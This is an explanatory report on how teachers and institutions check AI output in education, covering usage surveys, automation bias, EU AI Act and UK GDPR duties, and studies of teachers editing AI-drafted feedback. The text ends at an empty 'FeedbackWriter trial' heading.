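# Human oversight of AI in schools and training providers, and the wellbeing of learners and staff

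## What AI produces in education and what it means for a person to check it

Schools, colleges, universities and training providers (organisations that teach vocational courses or apprenticeships) use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad forms. "Narrow" systems do one job, such as choosing a pupil's next maths question, and have been part of education software for years. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound on request, and came into wide use after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *A learning curve?* (Samson and Pothong, 2025), a review of AI in UK schools for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Nuffield Foundation, found that teachers and pupils mostly used general products such as ChatGPT, and did so informally. It also found little evidence on how effective AI products made for education were.

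Both forms make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person understand, question, change or stop an AI system's output before or after it affects someone. In education, the reviewer is the teacher, tutor, assessor or other member of staff whose job is to check the output. What the reviewer needs to know and how long the check takes depend on the output.

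### Outputs for students and outputs about them

Some AI outputs are for students, who read them, work through them or reply to them. Others are about students, and other people use them to make a judgement.

| Output | Everyday example | Who usually sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| *For students* | | |
| Lesson or worksheet | A teacher asks a chatbot for twenty fraction problems with answers | The teacher |
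| Feedback | A tool drafts comments on a history essay | The teacher, or the student if the tool sends comments directly |
| Tutoring message | A chatbot gives a hint on an algebra problem in the evening | The student |
| *About students* | | |
| Mark | A tool suggests 14 out of 20 for an essay | The teacher |
| Misconduct flag | A detector rates an assignment as probably AI-written | The lecturer |
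| Risk score | Software ranks apprentices by their chance of dropping out | The tutor or a manager |
| Safety alert | Monitoring software picks out a search about self-harm | The safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection |
| Report to parents | A chatbot turns a teacher's notes into an end-of-year paragraph | The teacher |

A physics teacher can find a wrong formula in a worksheet by reading it, but to find an error in a dropout score, a reviewer needs to know the student or the data that went into the score. A faulty worksheet may mislead a whole class, though any one of thirty students might notice the mistake. A false misconduct flag affects a single student, who has every reason to dispute it but may have no way of seeing how the software reached it. When monitoring software misses a child in danger, there is no output for anyone to question.

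One product can generate both kinds of output. Marking software may write comments for a student and also give the student a score, and a chatbot that tutors students may also alert staff when a student mentions self-harm.

### How many teachers and students use AI

About four in five UK teachers now use AI for work. In *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*, Kenney reports a figure of 80%, from a YouGov poll of 1,033 teachers in June 2026 for Bett, an education technology trade show. The National Education Union's *State of education* survey of teachers in English state schools put it at 76% in February 2026, up from 53% a year earlier. In the December 2025 wave of the Department for Education (DfE) survey *School and college voice*, 82% of primary and 78% of secondary teachers said they had ever used generative AI in their role. Reports of the YouGov poll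 differ on weekly use. Kenney gives four in ten, whereas Bett Brasil gives 52%, up from 26% in 2025.

Teachers use AI mostly to produce material for students. In the YouGov poll, 76% of the teachers who used AI made lesson resources with it, 39% used it for pupil reports and 8% for marking. Estimates for marking vary widely. The union's figure is 7% of all teachers. DfE found 8% of primary users and 34% of secondary users, but its category also included assessments, plagiarism checks and feedback. Wespieser (2026), in *From novelty to normal*, uses data from the daily polling app Teacher Tapp to put the figure at 46% of AI users, and adds that this use "remains more limited in depth". Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap, since a teacher who once asked a chatbot to comment on a paragraph could answer yes or no. None of these polls covers staff at training providers.

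The highest figures for AI use among students come from universities. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 95% used AI in some way and 94% used it to help with assessed work. In the United States, 70% of 13- to 17-year-olds surveyed for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) said they use AI tools for schoolwork. The Pew Research Center found a lower figure of 54% for the same ages, but it asked only about chatbots (*More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, The Star, 2026). In Britain, a National Literacy Trust survey from early 2025 found that 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds used generative AI.

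Much of the AI output that students read therefore reaches them without review. In the DfE survey, only 3% of primary and 19% of secondary teachers said that they ever allow pupils to use generative AI in the work they set. Among American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use general tools such as ChatGPT and 14% use purpose-built tutors. Schools had blocked an AI tool for 44% of these teenagers, and more than half of those affected switched to a personal device. Human oversight by a school covers the AI that the school or its staff bring in, which may be the smaller part of what a student sees.

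### Checking before release and checking after

Where a school does have control, it can have a person check AI output at either of two points. In review before release, a person must approve, edit or reject each output before it reaches the student or takes effect, as when a teacher reads a generated worksheet before photocopying it. In monitoring after release, the output reaches the student at once, and a person sees logs, samples or alerts later.

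Whether a teacher can check AI output before students see it depends on how much there is and how quickly students need it. If a tool drafts feedback on thirty essays and the teacher spends two minutes on each draft, checking them takes an hour, which the teacher can find the next day. If the same thirty students spend a fifty-minute lesson with a tutoring chatbot and each receives twenty replies, there are 600 replies to check. At ten seconds each, reading them would take 100 minutes, twice the length of the lesson. The students would have to wait, and would lose the immediate answers that are the reason for using the chatbot.

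The volume of AI output limits what staff can check, even when nothing is urgent. A college that scores several thousand students for risk every week will not have staff read every score, so it sets a threshold and sends only the cases above it to a reviewer. The reviewer can then catch false alarms, in which the system flags a student who has done nothing wrong or is in no danger. But the reviewer will not catch a student whom the software wrongly scored as safe, because no reviewer opens files below the threshold.

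Monitoring after release also finds problems that review before release cannot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or halts a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results over days or weeks and then retrain it, redesign it or change how staff use it. Its example of systemic oversight is fairness between groups. If a marking tool gave slightly low marks to students writing in a second language, each mark might look defensible to the teacher approving it, and only a comparison across hundreds of scripts would expose the pattern. A school with a marking tool therefore has reason to use both kinds of oversight.

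The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises in a checklist that oversight should be proportionate to risk. It calls for more formal and fail-safe checks on high-risk processing and accepts lighter ones elsewhere. A vocabulary quiz, for example, needs a lighter check than a misconduct accusation.

### What makes a check more than a formality

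*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to reliably avert a risk. The person must have some way to affect the risk (causal power), know that the risk exists and what would reduce it (epistemic access), be able to carry the action through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). The paper argues that the first three together are enough to make someone morally responsible for the outcome, and that effective oversight requires this responsibility. If that is right, a school that gives a teacher no power to change a result, or no way of knowing that it is wrong, cannot fairly blame the teacher for letting it through.

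A person checking AI output in a school or college needs information beyond the output itself, such as the essay next to the suggested mark, or the sentences that set off an alert. They also need enough subject knowledge to judge the output, because a history teacher covering a chemistry lesson may read a generated worksheet carefully and still miss an error.

Gaube and colleagues list time among the organisational factors on which oversight depends. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives fatigue as an example of lost self-control, which teachers who mark late at night will recognise. Wespieser reports that 35% of teachers in England who do not use AI believe it will not save them time because the outputs need checking.

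The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the AI. For a tool that recommends university applicants, Sterz and colleagues say it may be enough that the person can disregard the recommendation and report problems to the supplier. They warn against "pseudo-options", choices that seem to influence a system but make no difference. Formal authority may not be enough. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), in its summary of earlier EDPS guidance, also lists the ability to act without fear of repercussions.

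Last, the reviewer needs a reason to use that authority. Lecturers who have to write a justification only when they disagree with the software have a reason to agree with it.

When these needs are not met, the organisation still has a named person and a signature. Gaube and colleagues call the result an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The law firm DLA Piper describes the most common version, in which a governance document keeps a person "in the loop" but the workflow gives that person little time or information. This is a real risk in schools because many teachers get little support. Of the UK teachers in the YouGov poll, 41% had received no AI training or support from their school. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers,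 in which 58% had no formal or informal guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a reviewer is really checking AI outputs or approving them as a formality. Software can most easily record the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that reviewers pass on unchanged, but this rate can be similar in both cases. If five out of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread has an acceptance rate of 100%, and one who finds and corrects every error has a rate of 95%. The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct, shows the difference clearly, since it is zero for the first reviewer and 100% for the second. Measuring it requires knowing beforehand which outputs are wrong, so researchers usually have to plant the errors themselves.

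### Automation bias and anchoring

A reviewer with all five things may still miss errors, for reasons psychologists studied long before generative AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A lecturer may act on a wrong flag because the software raised it, and a safeguarding lead may assume that learners were safe in a week when the monitoring system raised no alerts. Sterz and colleagues also note that people who trust a system too little, or themselves too much, override correct outputs.

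Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards a number or judgement they have already seen, whoever supplied it. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, even though the spin obviously had nothing to do with the answer.

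Automation bias and anchoring may both be at work when a teacher sees a suggested mark of 14 and settles on 14, but they call for different remedies. Teaching staff how often the software errs might reduce automation bias. It would do little about anchoring, which a colleague's pencilled mark can also cause. The surest way for a teacher to avoid anchoring is to mark the essay before seeing the suggestion. A researcher can separate the two effects by showing all markers the same number, telling half that it came from a person and half that it came from a machine. If the second group's marks are drawn closer to the number, the difference is automation bias.

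### What parents and pupils in England said in 2024

The most detailed account of what families in England expect from this checking is *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (2024), which is now more than two years old. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it in August 2024, after commissioning workshops that February and March with 72 parents and 36 pupils in Birmingham, Bristol and Newcastle. Each participant spent four to six hours hearing from experts and officials and debating possible uses of AI.

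Human oversight was among their main conditions for accepting AI in schools. They wanted teachers to check any resources, marking or feedback that AI produces, and teachers or external markers to assess any exam that AI had marked. One reason was that they assumed an AI error would be harder to put right than a teacher's, which a parent can raise in conversation.

They became less comfortable with AI as the stakes rose. They accepted its use for lesson plans, class tests, feedback and marking classwork, but not for marking exams, because a wrong mark could damage a child's prospects. They were unsure about tools that help to decide what support a pupil needs, and about personal tutor chatbots, which some would accept if a teacher monitored the tool and "signed off" on it. That condition is ambiguous for a chatbot, because a teacher can sign off on the product or on a log of past conversations,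 but hardly on each reply before the pupil reads it.

The workshops had few participants, and DSIT noted that their opinions shifted during the sessions. Only a handful had deliberately used tools built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The workshops are useful for understanding people's reasons, but they are a weak basis for estimating what share of parents would hold the same views today.

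### What wellbeing means and how researchers measure it

Besides wrong answers, parents in those workshops worried about screen time, loss of contact with teachers and the effect on children's mental health. Researchers treat such concerns as questions of wellbeing, meaning how people feel and function. They assess it by measuring things such as anxiety, mood, motivation, belonging, loneliness, workload and burnout.

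Wellbeing is mostly measured with standard questionnaires. The Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale has 14 positively worded statements about things such as feeling useful or thinking clearly. People rate how often each was true of them over the past two weeks, for a total between 14 and 70. On the UCLA Loneliness Scale, people rate how often they feel, for example, left out or isolated. For staff, the Maslach Burnout Inventory measures emotional exhaustion, detachment from the people one works with, and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Schools in England also collect their own data. In the DfE survey, 87% of primary and 91% of secondary leaders said their school collects data on whether pupils feel safe. For data on belonging, the figures were 49% and 76%.

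All of these are self-reports, which are reasonable evidence of feelings, since students know best whether they are lonely. They are much weaker evidence of causes. Around 40% of the undergraduates polled by Stephenson and Armstrong said that AI affects their loneliness, with roughly equal numbers saying it makes it better and worse, but this is only what they believe AI has done to them. Most American students in a survey by the research organisation RAND feared that AI was eroding critical thinking, but Education Week (2026) quotes RAND's Heather Schwartz as saying that thinking it does harm "isn't proof". People can also badly misjudge their own learning. In a case study of medical students described by The Decoder, those who relied on AI alone, without human feedback, performed worst and felt most confident.

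A survey that measures students' AI use and loneliness can show that the two are correlated, but not whether chatbots make students lonely, lonely students seek out chatbots, or something else, such as moving away from home, leads to both. Following the same students for a year helps to establish which came first, but something else may still have caused both.

A randomised trial deals with them by randomly assigning students to use a tool or not. The groups then start out alike on average, so if their scores later differ by more than chance would produce, the tool is the likely reason. The result still covers only one tool, one set of students and a limited number of weeks, and knowing which group they are in may affect how students answer the questionnaire. It is also hard to find a group without AI when 95% of undergraduates already use it, so in practice a trial often compares a particular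 tool with whatever the students would otherwise have used.

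## What laws and official policies require of the person who checks

Governments wrote rules for AI in education before researchers had run many trials of its effects. Most of these rules rely on a person to catch errors, but they differ in who must make sure that person can. The European Union (EU) divides that job between the company that supplies a system and the school that uses it. UK data protection law gives students extra rights when nobody meaningfully checks an important decision about them. Education departments in England, the United States and Australia mostly rely on guidance.

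### The education uses that the EU treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and attaches extra duties to a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Schools may use a high-risk system as long as they and its supplier meet those duties. Annex III of the Act, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, lists four high-risk uses in education and vocational training:

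- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can enter
- monitoring students during tests and detecting prohibited behaviour

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. Software that matches applicants to apprenticeships is high-risk, but a chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements is not. For learning outcomes, the Commission distinguishes summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a student to improve. A tool that proposes marks for a quiz is high-risk if the quiz counts towards a final grade, while a maths program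 that only adjusts the difficulty of the next question is not high-risk.

That reading excludes most tutoring software from the high-risk rules. It is narrower than the Annex, which expressly includes results that steer learning. The European Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, so the final version may differ.

The Commission also reads the exam category narrowly. It counts software that monitors students by webcam during an exam as high-risk, but not software that checks homework or essays for plagiarism, because students did that work unsupervised. By the same reasoning, a detector that flags an essay as AI-written falls outside the category. So does software that monitors corridors for bullying, although it may be high-risk under the Act's separate rules on biometric identification. The high-risk rules therefore don't help a lecturer who receives a flag about an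 essay, even though a false accusation can seriously harm a student.

According to the Commission, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", so a supplier cannot take a system off the list by adding a human reviewer. The Act does exempt some minor tasks, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given or checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording. No exemption applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically using their personal data to evaluate things about them.

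One of the Commission's examples of an exempt tool is hard to accept. An invigilator who suspects a student of cheating in an online test uses an AI system to check the suspicion. The Commission treats the system as merely improving a "previously completed human activity", but the invigilator has not yet decided whether to report the student, and a result that supports the suspicion could easily settle that decision.

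### What the supplier and the school must each do

Article 14 of the Act deals with the design of high-risk systems. The supplier, which the Act calls the "provider", must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
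- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the "deployer", here the school or college, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The school must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell students when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps staff to make them. If the school has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the regulator.

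Together the two articles cover much of what a reviewer needs, including training, the authority to overrule the system and information about it. Neither mentions time, although "necessary support" could include it, and neither addresses the reviewer's incentives. Article 14 names automation bias but not anchoring.

The articles also do not set a minimum share of errors that the person checking must catch. On a minimal reading, a supplier could comply by providing a warning and an override button, and a school could comply by training a tutor to use them, without either finding out how many errors the tutor misses.

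### When the EU duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards that suppliers need were late.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
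| Articles 14 and 26, for new education systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Articles 14 and 26, for other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

Schools therefore do not have to comply with Article 26 yet. A private college that buys a marking tool in November 2027 may never have to comply if the supplier does not significantly change the tool's design.

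The duty about staff knowledge already applies to every organisation that uses AI in its work, but it has become easier to meet. Schools and suppliers previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they have to take measures to support it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. A college that runs a training session might meet the new requirement even if its tutors learn little.

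The ban on using AI to infer people's emotions in education institutions applies even if a person checks the results. It covers both selling and using such AI, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields gives anger, happiness and sadness as examples of the emotions covered, and says the reason for the ban is the imbalance of power between institutions and the people in them. A school that used AI cameras to pick out frustrated pupils during lessons could not make this lawful by asking a teacher to confirm each result.

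The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's summary of the EU AI Act. About a year after the Act's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that authorities had not announced any enforcement action under them.

### UK law on solely automated decisions

A college that operates only in England is outside the EU Act, though it may buy software that a supplier designed to comply with that Act. The college must follow the UK GDPR, the main UK law on personal data. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

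The rules apply when a decision about someone is both "solely automated" and significant. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. If software rejected a college application without anyone looking at the case, the decision would probably meet both conditions.

The old law generally prohibited such decisions, with narrow exceptions. The new one allows most of them if the organisation tells people about the decision, lets them give their side, gives them access to a person who can intervene, and lets them contest the result. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits apply to decisions that use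 sensitive data, such as a student's health or ethnicity. These require either the student's explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

In the UK, a meaningful check by a person takes a decision out of these rules, whereas in the EU a high-risk system stays high-risk however carefully people check it. The UK student then loses the specific right to demand a person's intervention. That loss makes sense if the check is real, since a person has already considered the case. But the exemption also gives a college a reason to call its check meaningful when it is not.

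The Act does not define meaningful involvement in any detail. It requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and it lets ministers make regulations about which arrangements count as meaningful. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance on the new rules and will inform a statutory code of practice.

The ICO has been more specific about recruitment. According to Chambers and Partners' summary of its position, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. By that standard, a tutor who looks through a sample of decisions a week later is not meaningfully involved in them, even if the sample helps to find faults. In a May 2026 impact assessment, the ICO reported evidence that organisations were applying the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

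### Who is answerable for AI-assisted work in England

Most AI output in schools is not a decision about a student, so these rules do not apply to it. For lesson plans, letters and reports, schools in England look to the Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023, updated August 2025), a policy paper for schools and colleges. The paper states that the person who produces a document, and their organisation, remain professionally responsible for its quality and content, whatever tools they used.

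Under the policy, if a teacher sends home an AI-written report that describes the wrong child, neither the teacher nor the school can pass responsibility to the chatbot. The policy does not give the teacher more time to read thirty reports. The Department for Education has separate safety standards for AI products, and Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, has its own rule on AI marking.

### The United States and Australia

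The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU Act. In a July 2025 letter, the US Department of Education told its grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI for teaching materials, tutoring and careers advice. The principles for responsible use in the letter include keeping educators in charge, but the letter does not set out a procedure for checking AI output.

State laws vary widely. Ohio's 2025 budget law, House Bill 96, required every public school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. Illinois's House Bill 1859, passed in 2025, requires a qualified person to teach each community college course but lets that person use AI to help. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

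The Illinois and Nevada laws reserve certain jobs for people. This is easier to enforce than a duty to check, because an inspector can find out whether a course has a human teacher much more easily than whether the teacher read the AI's feedback. But these laws do not address errors in the AI output that staff are still allowed to use.

Australia's education ministers agreed a national framework for generative AI in schools in 2023. Under it, teachers and school leaders keep control of decisions and remain accountable for those that AI supports. People affected should also be able to question the AI's outputs and any decision based on them. This holds even when a person has been involved, whereas the UK's legal safeguards no longer apply in that case. The framework is only guidance, however, so a parent whose school ignores it cannot seek a penalty. China has put more emphasis on limiting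 pupils' access. Its education ministry's 2025 guidelines bar primary pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own.

### A worked case: placing students in ability groups

Suppose a college has 400 new maths students. Software uses their previous grades and a placement test to recommend a beginner, intermediate or advanced group for each student. A tutor sees the list and approves it.

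If the college is in the EU, the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives a nearly identical example: a tool that recommends to educators whether a student should be in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes. The tutor's approval does not change the classification. The exemptions probably do not apply either, because the software uses personal data to evaluate each student. A tool that only suggested questions for the tutor to ask each student would be exempt, and one that students used on their own to choose a course would fall outside the high-risk category.

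The college's duties for a new system begin on 2 December 2027. It will have to choose a tutor who has suitable training and the authority to move students. It will also have to tell the students about the software, monitor the results and keep the logs. The supplier will have to enable the tutor to understand and reverse a recommendation.

In England, whether placing a student in a group counts as a significant decision depends on what the group leads to. If students can change groups after six weeks, the placement probably does not count. It is more likely to count if the lowest group takes only the foundation tier of GCSE maths, in which the highest possible grade is 5, because a student in that group could not get the 6 they might need for a later course.

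It also depends on what the tutor does. A tutor who approves all 400 placements in two hours has 18 seconds for each. If the screen shows only names and groups, the tutor's involvement would be hard to call meaningful, and the college would have to provide the four safeguards for significant placements. The college has a much stronger case if the tutor can see the test answers and previous grades, talks to students near the boundaries, and moves some of them before teaching starts.

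A sensible college would let every student question their group placement anyway. This takes little effort and avoids a later argument about whether 18 seconds was enough. Students may also know things the tutor doesn't, such as whether they were ill on the day of the placement test.

### AI marking and academic judgement

The law gives university marks unusual protection. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales, cannot consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. A student can complain that a university lost an essay or broke its own marking rules, but not that the essay deserved 68 instead of 58.

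Jim Dickinson argued in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (October 2026) that universities could lose this protection if they use AI to mark. The OIA defines academic judgement as a matter on which "the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and does not accept that a judgement qualifies merely because an academic made it. The protection therefore depends on whether an expert formed an opinion of the work, which is a question of fact that the OIA can examine.

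In a case the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to a detection tool. A university that had made AI an official part of marking could not simply deny using it, and would have to explain what the marker did after seeing the AI's suggestion.

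Under the usual plan, AI proposes a mark and an academic approves it. Dickinson doubts that this is enough, because disagreeing with a proposed mark takes extra work. The plan also saves time only if the academic does less of the thinking, and the protection depends on that thinking.

Universities can reasonably argue that an academic who reads the whole essay, compares it with the criteria and then accepts an AI's suggested mark of 62 has formed an opinion. A second marker often sees the first marker's comments and mark, and still exercises judgement in agreeing with them. The comparison is weaker when the academic only skims the essay, because a second marker who skims can at least rely on another expert's reading.

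The MBA case did not settle any of this, because the university denied using AI. Until the OIA or a court does, a university can best protect itself by having academics record a mark and brief reasons before they see the AI's suggestion. The university would then have evidence that an expert formed an opinion, although using AI would save less time.

### Does a duty to check reduce errors or only move the blame?

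Critics argue that these rules can make an organisation look careful without making its decisions more accurate. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. The policies can then help an organisation justify faulty software, because it can point to the person who approved the output. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

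The tutor with 18 seconds per student fits this description. If a student spends a year in the wrong group, the tutor is on record as having approved it. More accurate software might make the tutor's job harder. When 99 recommendations in 100 are right, long runs of correct ones give the tutor less and less reason to look closely at the next.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the EU rules, argues that a law that warns reviewers about automation bias is not enough to solve this problem. According to the paper, the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and a duty to raise awareness of it is hard to enforce. In the placement case, the supplier could put a clear warning on the screen but could not control how much time the college gave the tutor.

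Defenders of these rules can reply that the better ones place the main duty on the organisation. Article 26 requires the college to provide a competent tutor with authority and support, so a tutor's lack of either is evidence that the college has failed in its duty. The DfE also holds both the organisation and the individual responsible. Naming a person who has the power to change a result also helps after an error is found. Without one, a student who could prove that the software had used the wrong test score might find nobody able to change the result.

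This reply is convincing for errors that a student can see and challenge. It is much less convincing for errors that only the reviewer could have noticed, such as a generous mark for a weak essay, because no student will complain about them. Oversight of those errors should be judged by how many the reviewer catches. Green proposes requiring organisations to show that their oversight works before they adopt a system. A college could do this by hiding 20 deliberately wrong placements in the list of 400 and counting how many the tutor corrects before any student sees a result. Neither Article 26 nor the UK rules on automated decisions require such a test.

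## Lesson materials and written feedback that teachers check before use

Teachers can usually check AI-drafted lesson materials and written feedback before students see them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded what teachers did with these drafts, but few counted how many drafts were wrong, so it is hard to tell how well the checking worked.

### From a student's answer to the comment the student reads

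Tutoria, a feedback platform that works with Moodle and Google Classroom, follows a typical sequence. Suppose a chemistry teacher asks why potassium reacts more violently with water than sodium does, and a student writes that potassium is heavier. The teacher reads the answer and tags it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The software puts the question, answer and tag into a prompt, and a language model drafts a comment. The teacher accepts, edits or rewrites the draft before the student receives it.

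The draft might include the false claim that potassium has more outer electrons than sodium, when both have one. The teacher is the last person who can stop this error from reaching learners. Errors can also enter at other steps.

| Step | How an error can enter | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Student's answer | A correct answer hides faulty reasoning | The teacher, when tagging |
| Tag | The teacher misreads the answer | The teacher, on seeing the answer next to the draft |
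| Prompt | It leaves out what the class has learned | The teacher, if the draft looks out of place |
| Draft | The model gets a fact wrong or praises weak work | The teacher |
| Teacher's decision | The teacher misses an error or adds one | The student, if anyone |
| Delivery | The student misunderstands a correct comment | The teacher, in the student's next piece of work |

Language models are worse at noticing faulty reasoning when the final answer is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on AI-written solutions to competition maths problems. The model detected 93.5% of reasoning errors when the final answer was wrong, but 83% when it was right. Real students reach a correct answer through a misconception in only about 1.6% of cases. At that rate, the model would raise roughly 4.3 false alarms for each genuine case it found. Tutoria's tags avoid some of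 this difficulty if the teacher reads the student's reasoning as well as the answer.

### Most drafts reach students unchanged

Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, compared 1,349 AI feedback drafts from Tutoria with the comments that 117 teachers sent. The teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts (77.8%) unchanged. Fifty-seven teachers never edited a draft, while the tenth who edited most often changed about two-thirds or more of theirs.

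This is weaker evidence of inattention than it may seem. The teachers reviewed an average of 11.5 drafts each, but the spread was so uneven that many must have seen only a few, and a teacher who approves four good drafts has not neglected anything. Many drafts were also identical, and removing exact duplicates left 834 messages.

More importantly, the teachers had tagged each answer before the software drafted any feedback. They had made the main judgement with no draft to influence them, and a draft that follows the teacher's tag will often need no change. But the tag does not cover the explanation, so a draft can correctly tell the chemistry student that "heavier" is only part of the answer and then give a false reason.

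When teachers did edit the drafts, they mostly shortened them. Edited drafts went from an average of 48 words to 41 and kept most of their meaning. Teachers were more likely to edit drafts that gave detailed explanations or advice, which made up 60% of the edited drafts and 42% of the unedited ones. A few edits changed the substance. Teachers replaced congratulations with a remark that the answer was generic and incomplete, rewrote an English draft in Portuguese, and added a warning about plagiarism to a comment on a correct answer.

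Borchers and colleagues also tried to predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it. Given one edited and one unedited draft, their best model would pick out the edited one 75% of the time (an AUC of 0.75), compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.77, so the model may be only slightly better than guessing.

The researchers suggest that a more accurate model could direct teachers to the drafts most likely to need revision. This could save effort, but the model learns from teachers' past edits, which mostly changed length. It might therefore direct teachers to wordy drafts and away from short, wrong ones that earlier teachers had missed.

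*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) reports on a smaller pilot, in which 21 secondary teachers in Washington State tried the platform Colleague AI. Four of the paper's nine authors work for the company behind the platform. Thirteen teachers answered the survey on assessment. In their responses, 18% called the AI feedback incorrect or misleading and 24% called it vague or unhelpful. The 18% represents two or three people, and teachers could report only the faults they had noticed.

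### Why the acceptance rate cannot show whether checking works

Suppose two groups of teachers each review 1,000 drafts and, like the teachers on Tutoria, pass on 77.8% of them unchanged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts that teachers correct | 20 | 10 |
| Correct drafts that teachers edit for length or tone | 202 | 212 |
| Acceptance rate | 77.8% | 77.8% |
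| Catch rate | 100% | 5% |
| Wrong comments that reach students | 0 | 190 |

Group B makes as many edits as Group A, so a high number of edits does not prove careful checking. Because Borchers and colleagues did not count wrong drafts, their data cannot show which group the Tutoria teachers resemble. They warn against treating acceptance as agreement or trust, since teachers may also accept a draft because they are short of time or find editing a nuisance.

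The acceptance rate is useful only if someone also counts the errors in the drafts. In a trial of Google's tutoring model LearnLM, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, so human tutors could have approved nearly all of them without passing on many false statements.

Researchers can also plant errors to test how many people catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who had rated teaching videos checked an AI system's ratings of the same videos, some of which were deliberately wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, spotting 55% of those that were four points out compared with 29% of those that were two points out.

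After seeing the AI's rating, the experts revised their own in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was correct. Someone reading a log of these revisions could therefore have learned little about which errors the experts had noticed. Rating videos is a different task from reading feedback, so the 44% figure may not apply to teachers.

### The FeedbackWriter trial

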